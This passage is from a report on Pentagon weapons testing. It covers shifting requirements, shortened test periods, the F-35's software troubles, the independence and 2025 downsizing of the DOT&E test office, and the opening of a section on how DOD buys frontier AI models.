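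The Air Force had similar trouble with its Expeditionary Combat Support System, which was meant to replace more than 200 older logistics systems with commercial software. It canceled the system in 2012, after spending about $1 billion without gaining any significant military capability. Senate investigators later concluded that the Air Force had not prepared well enough to change how it worked to suit the software. Because the Air Force had not settled how its supply staff would work, it could not give the supplier stable requirements or judge whether the product met them.

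### A headset without a pass mark

The Army's augmented-reality headset, the Integrated Visual Augmentation System (IVAS), had a different fault. It was meant to give soldiers night vision, navigation and help with aiming, and its success depended on soldiers being willing to wear it. User acceptance was therefore one of the project's core measures, according to the DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the Army's Integrated Visual Augmentation System* (2022). Testers surveyed soldiers who had used the headset in operational tests, and the Army changed the system in response.

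However, the Army had not defined how much acceptance was enough. If 60 percent of surveyed soldiers said they would take the headset into combat, it would fail against a preset minimum of 75 percent. Without a minimum, officials could call the same result either a failure or progress, and a program office that wants to start production has good reason to call it progress.

The inspector general warned that buying the headset without user acceptance could waste up to $21.88 billion. Breaking Defense (2022) reported that Army officials strongly disagreed. The inspector general also recommended an Army-wide policy requiring program officials to define measures of user acceptance. Army Times' *DOD audit says Army's $22 billion mixed reality goggle needed more soldier input* (2022) reported that the Army's acquisition chief, Douglas Bush, disputed some of the findings.

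The warning was right about the risk, but the loss was much smaller. In June 2026, GAO put the cost of the program at $1.8 billion. The first two versions of the goggles are going into storage. In July, *US Army will mothball 10,000 sets of clunky IVAS goggles, report reveals* (Seck, 2026) reported that the Army was ending the program. The Army plans to develop a successor called Soldier Borne Mission Command.

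A minimum score would have given officials a clear reason to hold back production until soldiers accepted the design, and given the inspector general something definite to check, although it would not have made the headset better. A later section explains how to write such a requirement for an AI system.

### Letting requirements change safely

Buyers should not forbid all changes, because their requirements would go out of date. Users often find out what they need only by trying something, as the Defense Science Board's 1987 task force argued. Two companies that GAO visited for its 2004 audit, Motorola's software group and the database maker Teradata, estimated that they settled about 95 percent of requirements before design began and 98 percent before coding. In its reply to the audit, DOD said that it needed room for prototypes and experiments, and that foreign military developments could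 change its requirements without warning.

The companies in GAO's audit worked out how each proposed change would affect cost, schedule and performance, then negotiated with the customer over whether to include it in the current version or a later one. General Motors' engine and transmission unit released four to eight versions of its software a year, so a customer whose change missed one version did not have to wait long for the next.

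Iterative development is built around this choice. The team keeps a small set of requirements unchanged during each short round of building and testing, and holds new requests for a later round. Requirements can change a great deal over a year, but each set of test results applies to a version that stayed the same while the team tested it.

Future Combat Systems was supposed to work similarly, with five successive versions. But the Army and Boeing overlapped the versions more than the method normally allows, setting requirements for the next one before testing of the last had finished. Requirements then kept changing during design and coding, so developers faced frequent changes without the stable periods that make them manageable. GAO recommended stabilizing the requirements for each version, and DOD agreed.

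Short rounds create a problem of their own, because each one changes software that has already passed its tests. Suppose a team adds 20 tests in each of 50 two-week rounds. By the end, it should repeat all 1,000 tests whenever it changes the code. If each test takes a person half an hour, repeating them all takes one tester 500 hours, or more than 12 working weeks. A team that changes its code every day cannot do this by hand, so it will repeat a few tests and hope the software still passes the rest. If the tests are programs that each run in a minute, ten computers can run them all in under two hours every night. The team then learns about a fault within a day, when only a few changes could have caused it.

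This is why iterative development is safe only with automated regression tests. Without them, more frequent changes simply void the evidence faster.

A nightly run of automated tests repeats only the checks that someone has written, and when a requirement changes, some of those checks become wrong. An engineer then has to decide whether a failed test has exposed a fault or merely reflects the old requirement. Engineers under pressure to deliver may be tempted to rewrite the test until the software passes, so the buyer needs a record of changes to the tests as well as to the code. Some tests also need people or equipment. A computer can check every night that a headset's map loads, but soldiers have to wear the headset to find out whether they can fight in it. These tests are the most expensive, and the team has to choose when to repeat them. The supplier of a frontier AI service can also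 invalidate test results by updating the model, even if the buyer changes nothing.

Before accepting a change, the companies GAO studied analyzed its effects on cost, schedule and performance. A program office could reduce the problem by having the supplier also list the test results that the change would void and the price of repeating those tests. The radar's buyer, for example, might have to approve $2 million for tracking more aircraft and another $500,000 for retesting the map and everything else that shares the processor. The buyer might still want the change, but would be less likely to overlook the cost of retesting.

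## How fixed delivery dates shorten testing

Late changes to requirements delay a project as well as raising its cost. Testing of the complete system usually comes last, so when design or coding runs late and the delivery date doesn't change, less time is left for testing.

### What a late start costs

Suppose a supplier plans to build a system in two years, test it for 12 months and then deliver it. The system has 100 faults, and testers find those that remain at a constant rate of 15 percent a month, so after t months they have found a share of 1 − e^(−0.15t). In 12 months they find about 83 faults. If building takes nine months longer than planned and the delivery date stays the same, they have only three months to test and find about 36.

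Engineers also need time to repair the faults testers find. If repairing and retesting a fault takes two months, testers must find it at least two months before delivery for engineers to finish in time.

| Delay in building | Months left for testing | Faults found | Faults repaired and retested | Faults nobody has found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 83 | 78 | 17 |
| 3 months | 9 | 74 | 65 | 26 |
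| 6 months | 6 | 59 | 45 | 41 |
| 9 months | 3 | 36 | 14 | 64 |

Testers find most faults early in testing, so the first three months of delay leave nine faults undiscovered and the last three leave another 23. A manager who has already cut testing twice without much harm may expect a third cut to do no more harm than the others. To find 83 faults in three months, the testers would have to work four times as fast, which would take more people, equipment and test ranges than a late program usually has.

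Simple faults tend to appear in the first weeks of testing, while faults that depend on rare conditions or on the whole system working together tend to appear late. If a fixed delivery date cuts months from the end of testing, the faults missed might be few but serious.

Program managers have reasons to accept shorter testing. GAO's *DOD Operational Testing* (2015) observed that they may see cutting or postponing tests as a reasonable way to make up for overruns. Operational testing can also take a large part of the budget in the year it happens, when a late program has little money to spare. Its share of total cost is small. Michael Gilmore, then the director of DOT&E, reviewed 78 programs for *Key Issues Causing Program Delays in Defense Acquisition* (2011) and found that it added an average of only 0.65 percent. Some managers also fear that bad results could delay or endanger their programs,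 a belief that GAO's 1979 audit *Effectiveness of DOD Development Test and Evaluation* identified as one cause of inadequate testing.

### Ways of living with less test time

The simplest response to a fixed delivery date is to run fewer tests. The Air Force cut the flight tests of its Hypersonic Attack Cruise Missile from seven to five, and program officials told GAO that the schedule still had "effectively zero margin", according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon continues to 'struggle' with key weapons development timelines*. If one flight fails badly, the program probably cannot fit all five into its five-year schedule. The Air Force needs at least the first three flights to decide whether to buy the missile in fiscal year 2027.

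A program can also replace flights with simulation, but engineers must first show that the simulator behaves like the real aircraft. The F-35 program planned to deliver an updated model of the fighter to its combat simulator in late 2025, after only limited regression testing. Officials did not expect to accredit the model as realistic enough for operational testing until fiscal year 2027. The testers intend to wait for accreditation, but managers of a program with a nearer deadline might be tempted to use the results sooner.

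Officials can waive one of the conditions a program must meet to pass a milestone. They can also keep buying without passing the milestone. The Patriot PAC-3 air defense system missed some of its minimum requirements in a 2002 operational test, so DOD put off the decision on full-rate production. DOT&E's *Reasons Behind Program Delays* (2014) reported that the program had kept buying missiles since then without that decision.

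Deferring fixes for known faults, as the Air Force did with the KC-46 tanker, lets a program deliver on time but leaves users to work around the faults. The remaining response is concurrency, which means producing or fielding a system while still developing and testing it. In April 2026 the Air Force decided to start producing its T-7 training jet, although most developmental testing will run until April 2028 and some until May 2029.

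Concurrency saves time only if testing finds few faults. A factory that builds four aircraft a month during two years of testing will have built 96 by the end, and a design fault found in the last month may affect all of them. The department then has to pay for 96 repairs or accept the fault.

### The F-35's software

A 2014 study by DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, put the delay to the first operational use of Lockheed Martin's F-35 stealth fighter at up to six years. Toward the end of initial development, the program office proposed to stop developmental testing and move to a series of rapid upgrades. POGO, a watchdog group critical of the aircraft, reports in *F-35 Still No Finish Line in Sight* that DOT&E called the plan "not executable due to inadequate test resources".

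Initial operational testing of the F-35 ended in September 2023. DOT&E's *F-35 Lightning II*, a chapter of its annual report for fiscal year 2025, reports that 812 aircraft had been delivered to the US services by September 2025. About 650 had the older generation of computers, so the services had accepted hundreds of aircraft before testing ended. DOD approved full-rate production in March 2024. DOT&E noted that the services were then in the middle of a nearly year-long pause in accepting new F-35s because the latest ones did not work properly.

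The cause was Technology Refresh 3 (TR-3), the computer upgrade that also delayed Lockheed Martin's 2024 deliveries. Later improvements to the aircraft's sensors and weapons depend on TR-3, but it first had to run the existing functions on the new hardware. It first flew on a test aircraft in January 2023. Rosenberg (2023) reported that by November, Lockheed was flying it on newly built jets and hoped to resume deliveries as early as April 2024.

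Finished F-35s went into storage. To make their software stable enough to fly, the program switched off some combat functions that already worked on older F-35s. By mid-September 2024, the services had accepted 36 jets with this reduced software, and DOD was withholding $5 million per jet until the aircraft could fly in combat (Losey, 2024, *US has accepted 36 upgraded F-35s since lifting delivery pause*).

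In June 2025, AIN's *Lockheed Martin F-35 TR3 Upgrade Approaches Combat Capability* reported that Lockheed Martin had finished the upgrade except for confirming that one unnamed combat capability was reliable. But in its findings for the year ending that September, DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational testing office, reported that none of the 158 TR-3 aircraft the services had received was capable of combat. The program office had judged the first two versions of the software unsuitable for operational testing, and testers had not completed any dedicated operational tests, the formal trials that DOT&E approves. Part of the difference may be that a company can count software as finished once its engineers have written it, but DOT&E's measure is more useful to a buyer.

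Upgrades for the older jets also ran into trouble. DOT&E compared the last three versions of their software.

| Version | Test builds planned | Test builds needed | Planned release | Actual release | All planned functions? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30R06 | 4 | 7 | April 2021 | September 2021 | Yes |
| 30R07 | 3 | 8 | May 2022 | May 2022 | No |
| 30R08 | 3 | At least 13 | March 2023 | Still unreleased in September 2025 | No |

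The first version came out five months late but complete, the second came out on time with functions missing, and the third was both late and incomplete. Operational testers halted their work on 30R08 in February 2024 because of critical faults and unstable software, and did not begin dedicated tests until September 2025. During fiscal year 2025 they filed 17 deficiency reports, six of them in the most severe category. Many concerned functions that had worked in earlier versions, which DOT&E took as a sign of inadequate regression testing.

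Shortages of aircraft and staff made the lost time harder to recover. Most of the aircraft used for developmental testing had moved to TR-3, so operational testers spent much of the year flying unfinished versions of 30R08 to help the developers. A full operational trial needs eight working aircraft, which in practice means equipping 12, and the program had not funded enough. Testers ran only three of the nine cybersecurity tests planned for the year, mainly because their team had lost so many people.

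Some faults also go unrecorded after delivery. Pilots sometimes have to reset the aircraft's mission systems in flight, which could be disastrous in combat. The maintenance system does not log these resets automatically and pilots have tended to underreport them, so the official figures overstate the aircraft's reliability.

No new combat capability reached the F-35 fleet in fiscal year 2025. Bloomberg Government's *F-35 Software Upgrades 'Stagnated' as Jets Fly Iran Missions* reported in March 2026 that the fighters were flying over Iran without the upgrades. It also described the TR-3 software as mostly unusable during fiscal year 2025, but the Pentagon's test office, DOT&E, used that description for the 30R08 software in its chapter on the F-35.

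DOT&E expects the first dedicated operational tests of TR-3 to use the next software version, 40R03. In early 2025 it forecast that they would start around the summer of 2026, at least three years late, according to Army Times' *Key tests for latest F-35s will begin in 2026, two years after rollout*. Meanwhile, the fleet keeps changing. In June 2026 a Navy depot finished converting its first older F-35Bs, the Marine Corps version, to TR-3 (Satam, 2026, *FRCE Delivers First F-35Bs with Technology Refresh-3 Upgrades*). That month, Aviation Week's *Six F-35Bs Delivered To Marines So Far Without New Radars* reported that new jets were arriving with no radar because an improved model was late.

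Fixed dates were only part of the cause. The software was difficult, the new hardware had faults, and money for test aircraft came late. But the production line kept running, so each extra month of testing put more finished jets into storage, and the contractor's fee also rewarded delivery. These pressures made accepting aircraft that could not fight look better than waiting.

### Delivery dates that do not move

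GAO's July 2026 assessment suggests that other programs are losing test time in the same way. GAO measured how long major programs take to reach initial operational capability, which is when some units have a minimally useful version of a system and can operate and maintain it. The 43 programs that had reached it took 11 years on average. Another 17 that had not yet reached it expected to take more than 12 years on average. GAO thinks the true figure will be higher, because that average leaves out six programs that have missed their dates by so much that they are still setting new ones.

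GAO also looked more closely at 32 programs in development or early production. Only two had officially postponed initial capability by about a year or more since the previous assessment, down from six the year before. But eight others had kept their delivery dates while postponing steps that come before delivery, such as operational testing or the decision on full-rate production. GAO concluded that these delays left less time for the remaining steps and that the delivery dates were probably too optimistic.

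A program that postpones a step may still test as much as planned, since its schedule may have had some slack. But the office buying the next presidential aircraft, the VC-25B, told GAO that the compressed time for testing was its biggest risk.

Many schedules are unrealistic from the start. DOD has a faster route for buying weapons, meant to take no more than five years, but 18 of the 40 programs that entered it between 2018 and 2025 began with technologies that were not ready. Of the eight still on it, seven need more development before they can deliver anything usable. By contrast, the F-15EX fighter started with mature technologies and reached full-rate production within five years. GAO recommended that fast programs start only with mature technologies or develop immature ones separately, and DOD agreed.

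### Does testing cause the delays?

In 2011, two Pentagon studies examined program officials' long-standing complaint that testers cause delays by demanding too much. One team interviewed senior leaders, including those responsible for managing programs, and found no significant evidence that testers typically added unplanned requirements, cost or time. DOT&E separately reviewed 40 programs with significant delays. Problems found in testing caused some of the delay in 37 of them. Testing itself contributed in seven but was never the main cause, according to the Office of the Secretary of Defense's *Test and Evaluation of Defense Programs* (2011).

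DOT&E later repeated the exercise with more programs.

| Study | Delayed programs | Problems found by testing | Problems in running the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2011 | 40 | 37 | 7 |
| December 2011 | 67 | 56 | 8 |
| August 2014 | 115 | 87 | 26 |

Difficulties in running tests were usually practical, such as a missing target or a ship at sea. In December 2011 Gilmore found one program that testing alone had delayed, an Army communications system whose test unit had been sent overseas. By 2014 DOT&E had identified a second cause for that delay and concluded that test problems were never the sole reason for a delay.

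These figures come from DOT&E, the office the complaints were about, and they depend on how it sorted the causes. When a test reveals a fault and the program stops to repair it, DOT&E attributes the delay to the fault. That is fair if the fault would have harmed users, but if it was trivial and the testers insisted on a repair, a program manager could reasonably blame the testers. The studies also counted how many programs each cause affected, which is a poor guide to how many months of delay it added.

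In GAO's 2015 audit, military officials could name only 42 programs that had had a significant dispute with DOT&E over testing, out of the 454 it had overseen in the previous five years. GAO examined ten of the worst disputes and found that DOT&E had valid concerns in all of them. Three of the ten had large actual or potential effects on cost or schedule, and settling the disputes over the F-35 and a Navy destroyer added hundreds of millions of dollars. The officials chose the cases themselves, so they could have picked those where the testers were least reasonable. But GAO looked only at disputes, so it would have missed managers who accepted unnecessary tests without objecting.

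On balance, long delays come from finding faults late and rarely from testing itself. *Premature Weapons Testing Drains Military Budget* (2014) reports that 44 programs had significant problems in initial operational testing in 2013, and that a dozen of them had new problems that should have been found earlier. Carter and Gilmore, the two officials who signed the 2011 memo, added that programs often lacked the money and contract flexibility to deal with what testing revealed.

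### Testing earlier

In a December 2025 review, GAO found that DOD's policies do not encourage earlier testing for most weapon spending. Officials in nearly half of the eight programs GAO examined had not consulted testers when writing the acquisition strategy, the plan that shapes the contract. Air Force testers told GAO that obtaining a contractor's data and models had sometimes taken an extra year of negotiation.

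GAO made 13 recommendations. Twelve of them asked DOD as a whole and each of the three military departments to make the same three changes to their policies:

- give testers a say in the acquisition strategy
- test in repeated rounds, using digital twins (computer models that are updated with data from the real system)
- collect users' views throughout testing

The last recommendation would also make testers' involvement part of the department's acquisition policy. DOD agreed with seven recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. The Navy refused to require formal agreements with users because programs already had to work with fleet operators under its policy. The Air Force agreed with all three recommendations made to it but said its policy already satisfied two of them, which GAO disputed.

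DOD also asked what the changes would cost and save, but GAO did not provide an estimate. Its best figures come from a 2020 assessment, which reported that schedules had grown by 13.3 percent in programs that tested a prototype of the complete system before their critical design review, and by 43.2 percent in programs that did not. Programs with easier jobs can build a prototype sooner, so early testing probably explains only part of that gap.

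### The case for speed

Delivering a weapon late can also lead to deaths. Suppose soldiers are using an old vehicle in which 20 people die each year, and a new one would reduce that to eight. Delaying the new vehicle by nine months to restore its full test period would result in nine more deaths. Delivering it on time would leave 64 undiscovered faults instead of 17, as in the earlier example. If the 47 extra faults would cause fewer than nine deaths before the supplier repairs them, the army should accept the vehicle on time.

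This argument is probably right for many systems, because most software faults are a nuisance and few are deadly. But it is hard to know whether the remaining faults include deadly ones. The estimate of eight deaths a year also assumes that the new vehicle protects its crew, and a hidden fault could prevent it from doing so.

The Patriot's record in Iraq in 2003 supports both sides. DOT&E found that it performed well against simple Iraqi ballistic missiles, as expected from the operational test. But Patriot units also shot down two friendly aircraft, killing three allied airmen. The Army later changed the software to address problems found in the test and the war.

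Advocates of speed also argue that iterative development reveals faults sooner, because users start using the system while engineers can still change it cheaply. The leading companies in GAO's studies begin with the smallest product that customers find useful, but they test throughout. The F-35's upgrades were supposed to follow a similar method, but DOT&E found that the 30-series software had spent nearly four years in a cycle of flying, fixing and flying again. The cut-down TR-3 software was also a small first delivery, but pilots could not use it in combat.

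In November 2025 the Secretary of Defense ordered an overhaul of the whole acquisition system to get weapons to the field faster. The order called for better test facilities, fewer testing requirements and less oversight of testing. An accompanying strategy would adapt test plans to the size and type of each program and encourage experiments with equipment close to the final product. Congress also changed the law to require the system to deliver weapons "expeditiously". The reform deliberately accepts a greater risk that equipment will have faults in order to lower the risk that troops will go without it.

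GAO had finished its draft on testing policy months earlier and did not assess the reform, although it noted that the order was similar to several of its recommendations. Better facilities and earlier experiments should help programs find faults early enough to repair them. The case for reducing oversight is weaker, because DOT&E had already lost many of its staff and the Pentagon's own studies had found that testing itself caused few of the delays. Less oversight can therefore save much time only if programs also stop finding faults or repairing the ones they find.

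## How independent test offices are created and weakened

When a program runs late, the officials who decide how much testing to cut are often the ones who must show that the system passed. Whoever plans a test also decides how hard it will be, so these officials can usually get a good result without falsifying anything.

Suppose an air defense gun hits 80 percent of hovering helicopters but only 20 percent of fast, turning aircraft, and must hit 70 percent of its targets to enter production. If 90 of 100 test targets hover, the gun hits 74 and passes. If only 50 hover, it hits 50 and fails. Both scores are accurate, but the mix of targets determines whether the gun passes. A program manager who has defended the gun for years may sincerely believe that the first test is the fair one.

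### What independence requires

Moving the testers to another office helps only if the program cannot control them in other ways. The head of testing needs to report to someone who is not responsible for the program's cost and schedule, because otherwise a bad result hurts the person who decides the head of testing's next job. The testers must control the test plan, or the program can choose easy targets. They also need funding from outside the program's budget, because program managers may otherwise cut test funding when development costs more than planned.

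Testers need expertise and data to make much use of these rights. If they do not understand radar, they have to accept the maker's explanation of why a target got away, and without the raw data they cannot check that explanation. They also need the right to report to the legislature, because the whole department may want the weapon. With that right, they can make their objection known to lawmakers even if senior officials overrule them.

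### The Sergeant York and the 1983 law

Congress wrote many of these conditions into law in 1983, partly because of the Army's Sergeant York air defense gun. The Army chose Ford's design in May 1981 and had the company develop and produce the gun at the same time. According to Defense Media Network, deliveries began in 1983, before operational testing had reached its planned midpoint. In an early audit, GAO advised the Secretary of Defense not to endorse simultaneous development and production again until he could judge the results on the Sergeant York.

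Senator Warren's office (2026) counts the gun's test failures and the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam among the scandals that led Congress to act. The Senate voted 91 to 5 for an office to oversee operational testing, and the law creating that office, DOT&E, passed that September.

The tests most damaging to the York gun came after the law passed. In 1984 Secretary of Defense Caspar Weinberger ordered $54 million in tests under battlefield conditions, which the new office monitored. The office's director, Jack Krings, told Time that the gun was "not operationally effective in adequately protecting friendly forces". Weinberger canceled the gun in August 1985. The Los Angeles Times' *Shooting Down a Loser* put spending by then at $1.8 billion, and The Christian Science Monitor's *Scrapping the York gun* noted that no major weapon had previously been canceled after entering production.

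DOT&E supplied evidence for the decision to cancel the gun, but Weinberger made the decision. Congress had agreed to release more money only if he certified that the gun met its contract specifications. He concluded that it offered only "marginal improvements" over existing weapons, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *DIVAD gun gets the axe* (1985), and he also had to trim weapons spending. Krings had judged whether the gun protected troops, and it might still have failed to do so even if it had met every specification.

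### What the office can and cannot block

Title 10 of the U.S. Code, which covers the armed forces, sets out the director's position today. Its protections for the position are broad, but most have a gap.

| Part of independence | What the director has | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting line | Independence from buying officials and direct access to the Secretary of Defense | The President may remove the director, but must tell Congress why |
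| Test plan | Approval of operational test plans for major programs | Other programs count only if the director designates them |
| Money | A separate statement in the President's budget | There is no minimum amount |
| Expertise | "Sufficient professional staff" | The law gives no number |
| Data | All DOD records the director considers necessary | Records that only a contractor holds |
| Reports to Congress | An annual report, with an unclassified version | Publication depends on a separate law |

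Under the early law, operational testing of a major program could not begin until the director had approved the plan and its funding in writing. Approving plans is still the office's strongest power, because a program that needs the test cannot easily bypass that approval. The director can also send observers to any operational test and must make sure program managers hear promptly about safety concerns.

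DOT&E cannot legally shut a program down, however bad the test results are, and the Secretary may proceed despite an unfavorable report. The director can only advise on developmental testing, so the office has less influence while faults are still cheap to repair.

Congress has adjusted these protections several times. In 1993 it deleted a sentence under which the director reported to the Secretary personally, without anyone else's review. A year later it gave the director the right to take views straight to the Secretary. It also gave the office a role in live-fire testing, in which testers fire real munitions to see how well a system survives or how much damage it does. Interest in such tests dates to the 1980s, when Army officials allegedly misled lawmakers about the Bradley armored vehicle, according to Defense News' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns*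 (2026).

### The 2025 reorganization

On May 27, 2025, Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth ordered DOT&E to cut its civilian staff to 30 and end its contractor support within a week. The office then had 126 authorized civilian posts, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026).

GAO audited the reorganization between January and June 2026. It found that authorized posts had recovered to 45 by January, but unevenly. The cyber assessment program had nine of its original ten posts, while the land warfare group had five of 19.

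DOT&E's oversight list also shrank. It held between 237 and 266 programs from fiscal year 2021 to 2024, then dropped from 265 to 173 in 2025. The workload per person still rose, from about two programs per civilian post to nearly four, using the January 2026 staffing figure. These ratios are rough because they count administrative staff but not military staff or the contractors who had helped with the work.

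DOT&E removed some programs from oversight because they had finished testing or merged with others, or because DOD had canceled them. It removed others because it decided that oversight was no longer necessary. Little useful scrutiny is lost when a finished or canceled program is dropped, so the fall in the number of programs overstates the loss. But an office that has lost most of its staff also has reason to decide that a program no longer needs oversight.

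Critics have used different counts. POGO's *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk* reported that the number of programs under operational testing oversight fell from 251 to 152. POGO said the office made the cut on the day of the confirmation hearing for its next director, Amy Henninger. The office dropped the Next Generation Squad Weapon, which includes the Army's new XM7 rifle, from oversight. It also dropped space and missile defense efforts, according to Breaking Defense's *Lawmakers press Pentagon on cuts to oversight of key missile defense programs* (2025).

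The remaining action officers, who assess individual programs, told GAO that they had taken on more programs, sometimes in fields they did not know. They named electronic warfare as one gap. They also lost access to test data for about two months because the order had stopped work on a support contract with the Institute for Defense Analyses, the nonprofit that kept the data. The law still entitled the director to see all of DOD's records, but nobody in the office could open the database during that time.

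The reorganization also lowered the rank of the office's deputies. Military Times (2026) reported that the old deputy directors belonged to the Senior Executive Service and had roughly the standing of a two-star general. DOT&E gave their duties to action officers, who kept their existing jobs and had no supervisory authority. A junior official may find it harder to tell a general that a test plan is inadequate.

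GAO concluded that the cuts raised the risk of troops receiving weapons with undocumented shortfalls, but it did not report a confirmed case of a fielded system with an undetected fault. The conclusion rests partly on interviews with action officers, who have an interest in a larger office, though the staffing figures and the loss of data support their accounts. The lack of a confirmed case is only weak reassurance, because GAO finished its audit 13 months after the order, when many of the affected weapons would still have been in development, and because a smaller office is less likely to find such faults.

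### How fast programs escape oversight

DOT&E's legal duties center on major defense acquisition programs. Programs on DOD's fast route for buying weapons, formally called the middle tier of acquisition, fall outside that category. The director can designate a fast-route program for oversight but does not have to, and each addition takes staff from other work.

In fiscal year 2024 Congress gave DOT&E $10.6 million to oversee more fast programs. By February 2026 it oversaw only 15 of about 110. Some of the rest may be small prototypes that do not need outside oversight. But many fast programs began with immature technologies, and testing reveals more about such programs.

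Action officers told GAO that the military departments might use the route to avoid operational and live-fire testing, though GAO did not report that any department had done so. The department that wants the weapon has a say in which route the weapon takes, and that choice can determine whether anyone outside the department must approve the test plan. GAO asked Congress to consider whether the law should explicitly require oversight of fast programs.

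### The argument over the cuts

Hegseth justified the order by saying that an internal review had found redundant and non-essential functions in the office, that cutting them would save $300 million a year, and that the military services would be able to "go faster".

Each military department has its own test organizations, so the charge of duplication is partly fair. But those organizations belong to the departments that want the weapons. Officials who spoke to CNN said DOT&E was the only independent auditor of equipment across all the services.

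The savings are hard to check. In August 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, complained that DOD had provided no analysis to justify the cuts, and asked who had produced the $300 million figure. Even if the figure is right, one avoidable failure on the scale of the Sergeant York every six years would cancel the savings, without adjusting for inflation.

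Former senior defense officials who criticized the cuts accepted that they could speed up fielding, but at the risk of losing independent oversight, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’*. The cuts may save little time, because the Pentagon's earlier studies found that testing itself had rarely delayed programs.

Some critics also suspect that Hegseth cut DOT&E because it planned to oversee Golden Dome, President Trump's planned missile defense system. DOT&E put Golden Dome on its oversight list in late April 2025. Days later, Elon Musk's Department of Government Efficiency asked to meet the office, according to Bertrand's CNN report, *Hegseth gutted Pentagon office that said it would oversee testing*. Musk's company SpaceX was competing for a part in the project. *Behemoth Golden Dome may face lackluster scrutiny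 in Trump's Pentagon* (Albon, 2025) cites sources who said the oversight plan was at least part of the reason for the cuts. The Pentagon's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said the decision had "nothing to do with Golden Dome". The suspicious timing and the accounts of a few anonymous officials are not enough to establish why Hegseth acted.

Congress has since tried to repair some of the damage. In its defense law for fiscal year 2026, it told the Secretary to request enough money for the director to carry out the office's duties. In January, lawmakers added a statement of support to a spending bill, but the statement was not legally binding, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Lawmakers Boost Key Pentagon Test Office Slashed by Hegseth* (2026). They also asked for a report within 60 days on how the reorganization had affected testing, but DOT&E had not delivered it by May.

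In July the House passed a defense bill that would require the office to have enough deputy directors to supervise it, all from the Senior Executive Service, according to the text on Bill Sponsor. POGO (2026) reported that the vote was 216 to 212 and that negotiations with the Senate were about to begin in September. Senior deputies would restore some of the office's standing, but the provision would not restore any particular number of action officers.

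### Test reports taken offline

On July 30, 2026, a month after GAO's audit, DOT&E removed the links to 25 years of its annual reports from its public website. Defense News reported that readers now needed a DOD access card. A defense official explained that foreign adversaries could use AI to combine the reports into detailed profiles of American military weaknesses.

That danger is plausible, since details that are harmless individually can be revealing together. But these reports were unclassified and had been public for years, so any serious adversary could have kept copies. POGO (2026) reported that the files were still on the website on August 17 for anyone who knew the addresses, and then published its own archive. Hiding the old reports therefore does more to inconvenience the public than to protect secrets. Withholding future reports would keep more information from adversaries,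 but also from taxpayers and outside experts.

The Pentagon has restricted its weapons testing reports before. It kept them off its public website for a time in the 2000s, although anyone could ask for a printed copy. Tom Christie, who directed the testing office from 2001 to 2005, told the Center for Public Integrity that the thinking was "why advertise that our weapons don't work". Breaking Defense's *Pentagon tester to restrict info on weapons programs, raising transparency concerns* (2021) reported that the office planned that year to put some details only in a restricted edition. The office reversed that decision under pressure from Congress, according to Air Force Times' *Pentagon says it will reopen weapons testing reports to public*. In 2022 Congress tightened the law to require that any restricted report come with a version that needs no special handling.

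Warren and Norcross asked DOD to restore the reports and to explain by August 26 the analysis behind their removal. POGO argues the removal appears to break the law, because another statute requires DOD to publish reports it must send to Congress. The annual report must also assess where programs received waivers from testing requirements, which outsiders would otherwise struggle to discover. The next report is due by January 31, 2027.

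### Who tests the Pentagon's AI

The reorganization abolished two directorates, one of which handled strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. GAO's staffing figures do not show how many of the remaining staff can test AI. The cyber program kept most of its posts, but testing whether an intruder can break into a system takes different skills from testing whether its AI makes good decisions.

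After an AI-enabled system is removed from DOT&E's list, contractors and program offices still do the developmental testing, and the military department buying the system can still have its own test organizations test it. But that department, which wants the system, then judges whether the tests were hard enough.

The House bill would also require the Secretary of Defense and the military departments to set baseline standards for aided target recognition (software that helps identify targets) on small drones. Common standards would give testers something definite to measure against, but the provision does not give DOT&E a role in writing them.

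Even a fully staffed DOT&E would have only a limited view of frontier AI. The law defines operational testing as field tests of weapons, equipment or munitions for use in combat. That includes a drone whose AI picks out targets, but probably not a subscription to a model that summarizes documents in an office. The director's right to see DOD's records also does not cover a supplier's own test results unless DOD has obtained them.

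## How governments buy frontier AI in 2026

Agencies usually subscribe to a frontier model or order work under a larger agreement. How they buy a model largely determines how much testing it gets before staff use it. In the United States, agencies buy models through large Pentagon agreements, government-wide discounts, resellers and separate agreements for classified networks.

### The Pentagon's agreements with four developers

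In July 2025 DOD made agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI worth up to $200 million each. DOD pays only for the work it orders. According to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), DOD used "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most federal purchasing rules. These agreements appeal to companies that want to protect their intellectual property or avoid setting up special accounting systems for the government. But GAO had earlier found that they can reduce accountability and transparency.

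For its article *Experts worry about transparency, unforeseen risks as DOD forges ahead*, DefenseScoop asked DOD's Chief Digital and AI Office whether it had checked before making the awards that the models were safe for military use. An official replied that DOD would assess the models' opportunities and risks while building prototypes, and declined to say more. Anthropic said it conducted "rigorous safety testing" but gave no details of any tests for DOD. It also said it does not share its models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Access to the weights would let government testers study more than a model's answers.

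Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, told DefenseScoop that proper testing usually takes much longer than these awards had taken. Khlaaf also thought the models would probably fall short of the usual standards for critical military systems. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran DOD's first AI center, supported experiments but said that operational use requires both the companies' test results and the government's own tests. The official's reply placed DOD's assessment of military uses after the awards, though the official's silence does not prove that DOD had tested nothing.

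That order is reasonable for a prototype, since nobody can fully test a military application before it is built. But staff may come to rely on the prototype every day without anyone testing it again.

Developers pay for the general tests they run before releasing a model, but DOD has to pay for testing its own uses. A developer earns more when DOD orders more, so it benefits from testing for DOD only if good results lead to orders. With four competing developers, DOD could give each the same test and order more from those that do best. DOD couldn't do this with the KC-46 tanker once Boeing had won the contract.

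### A year for a dollar

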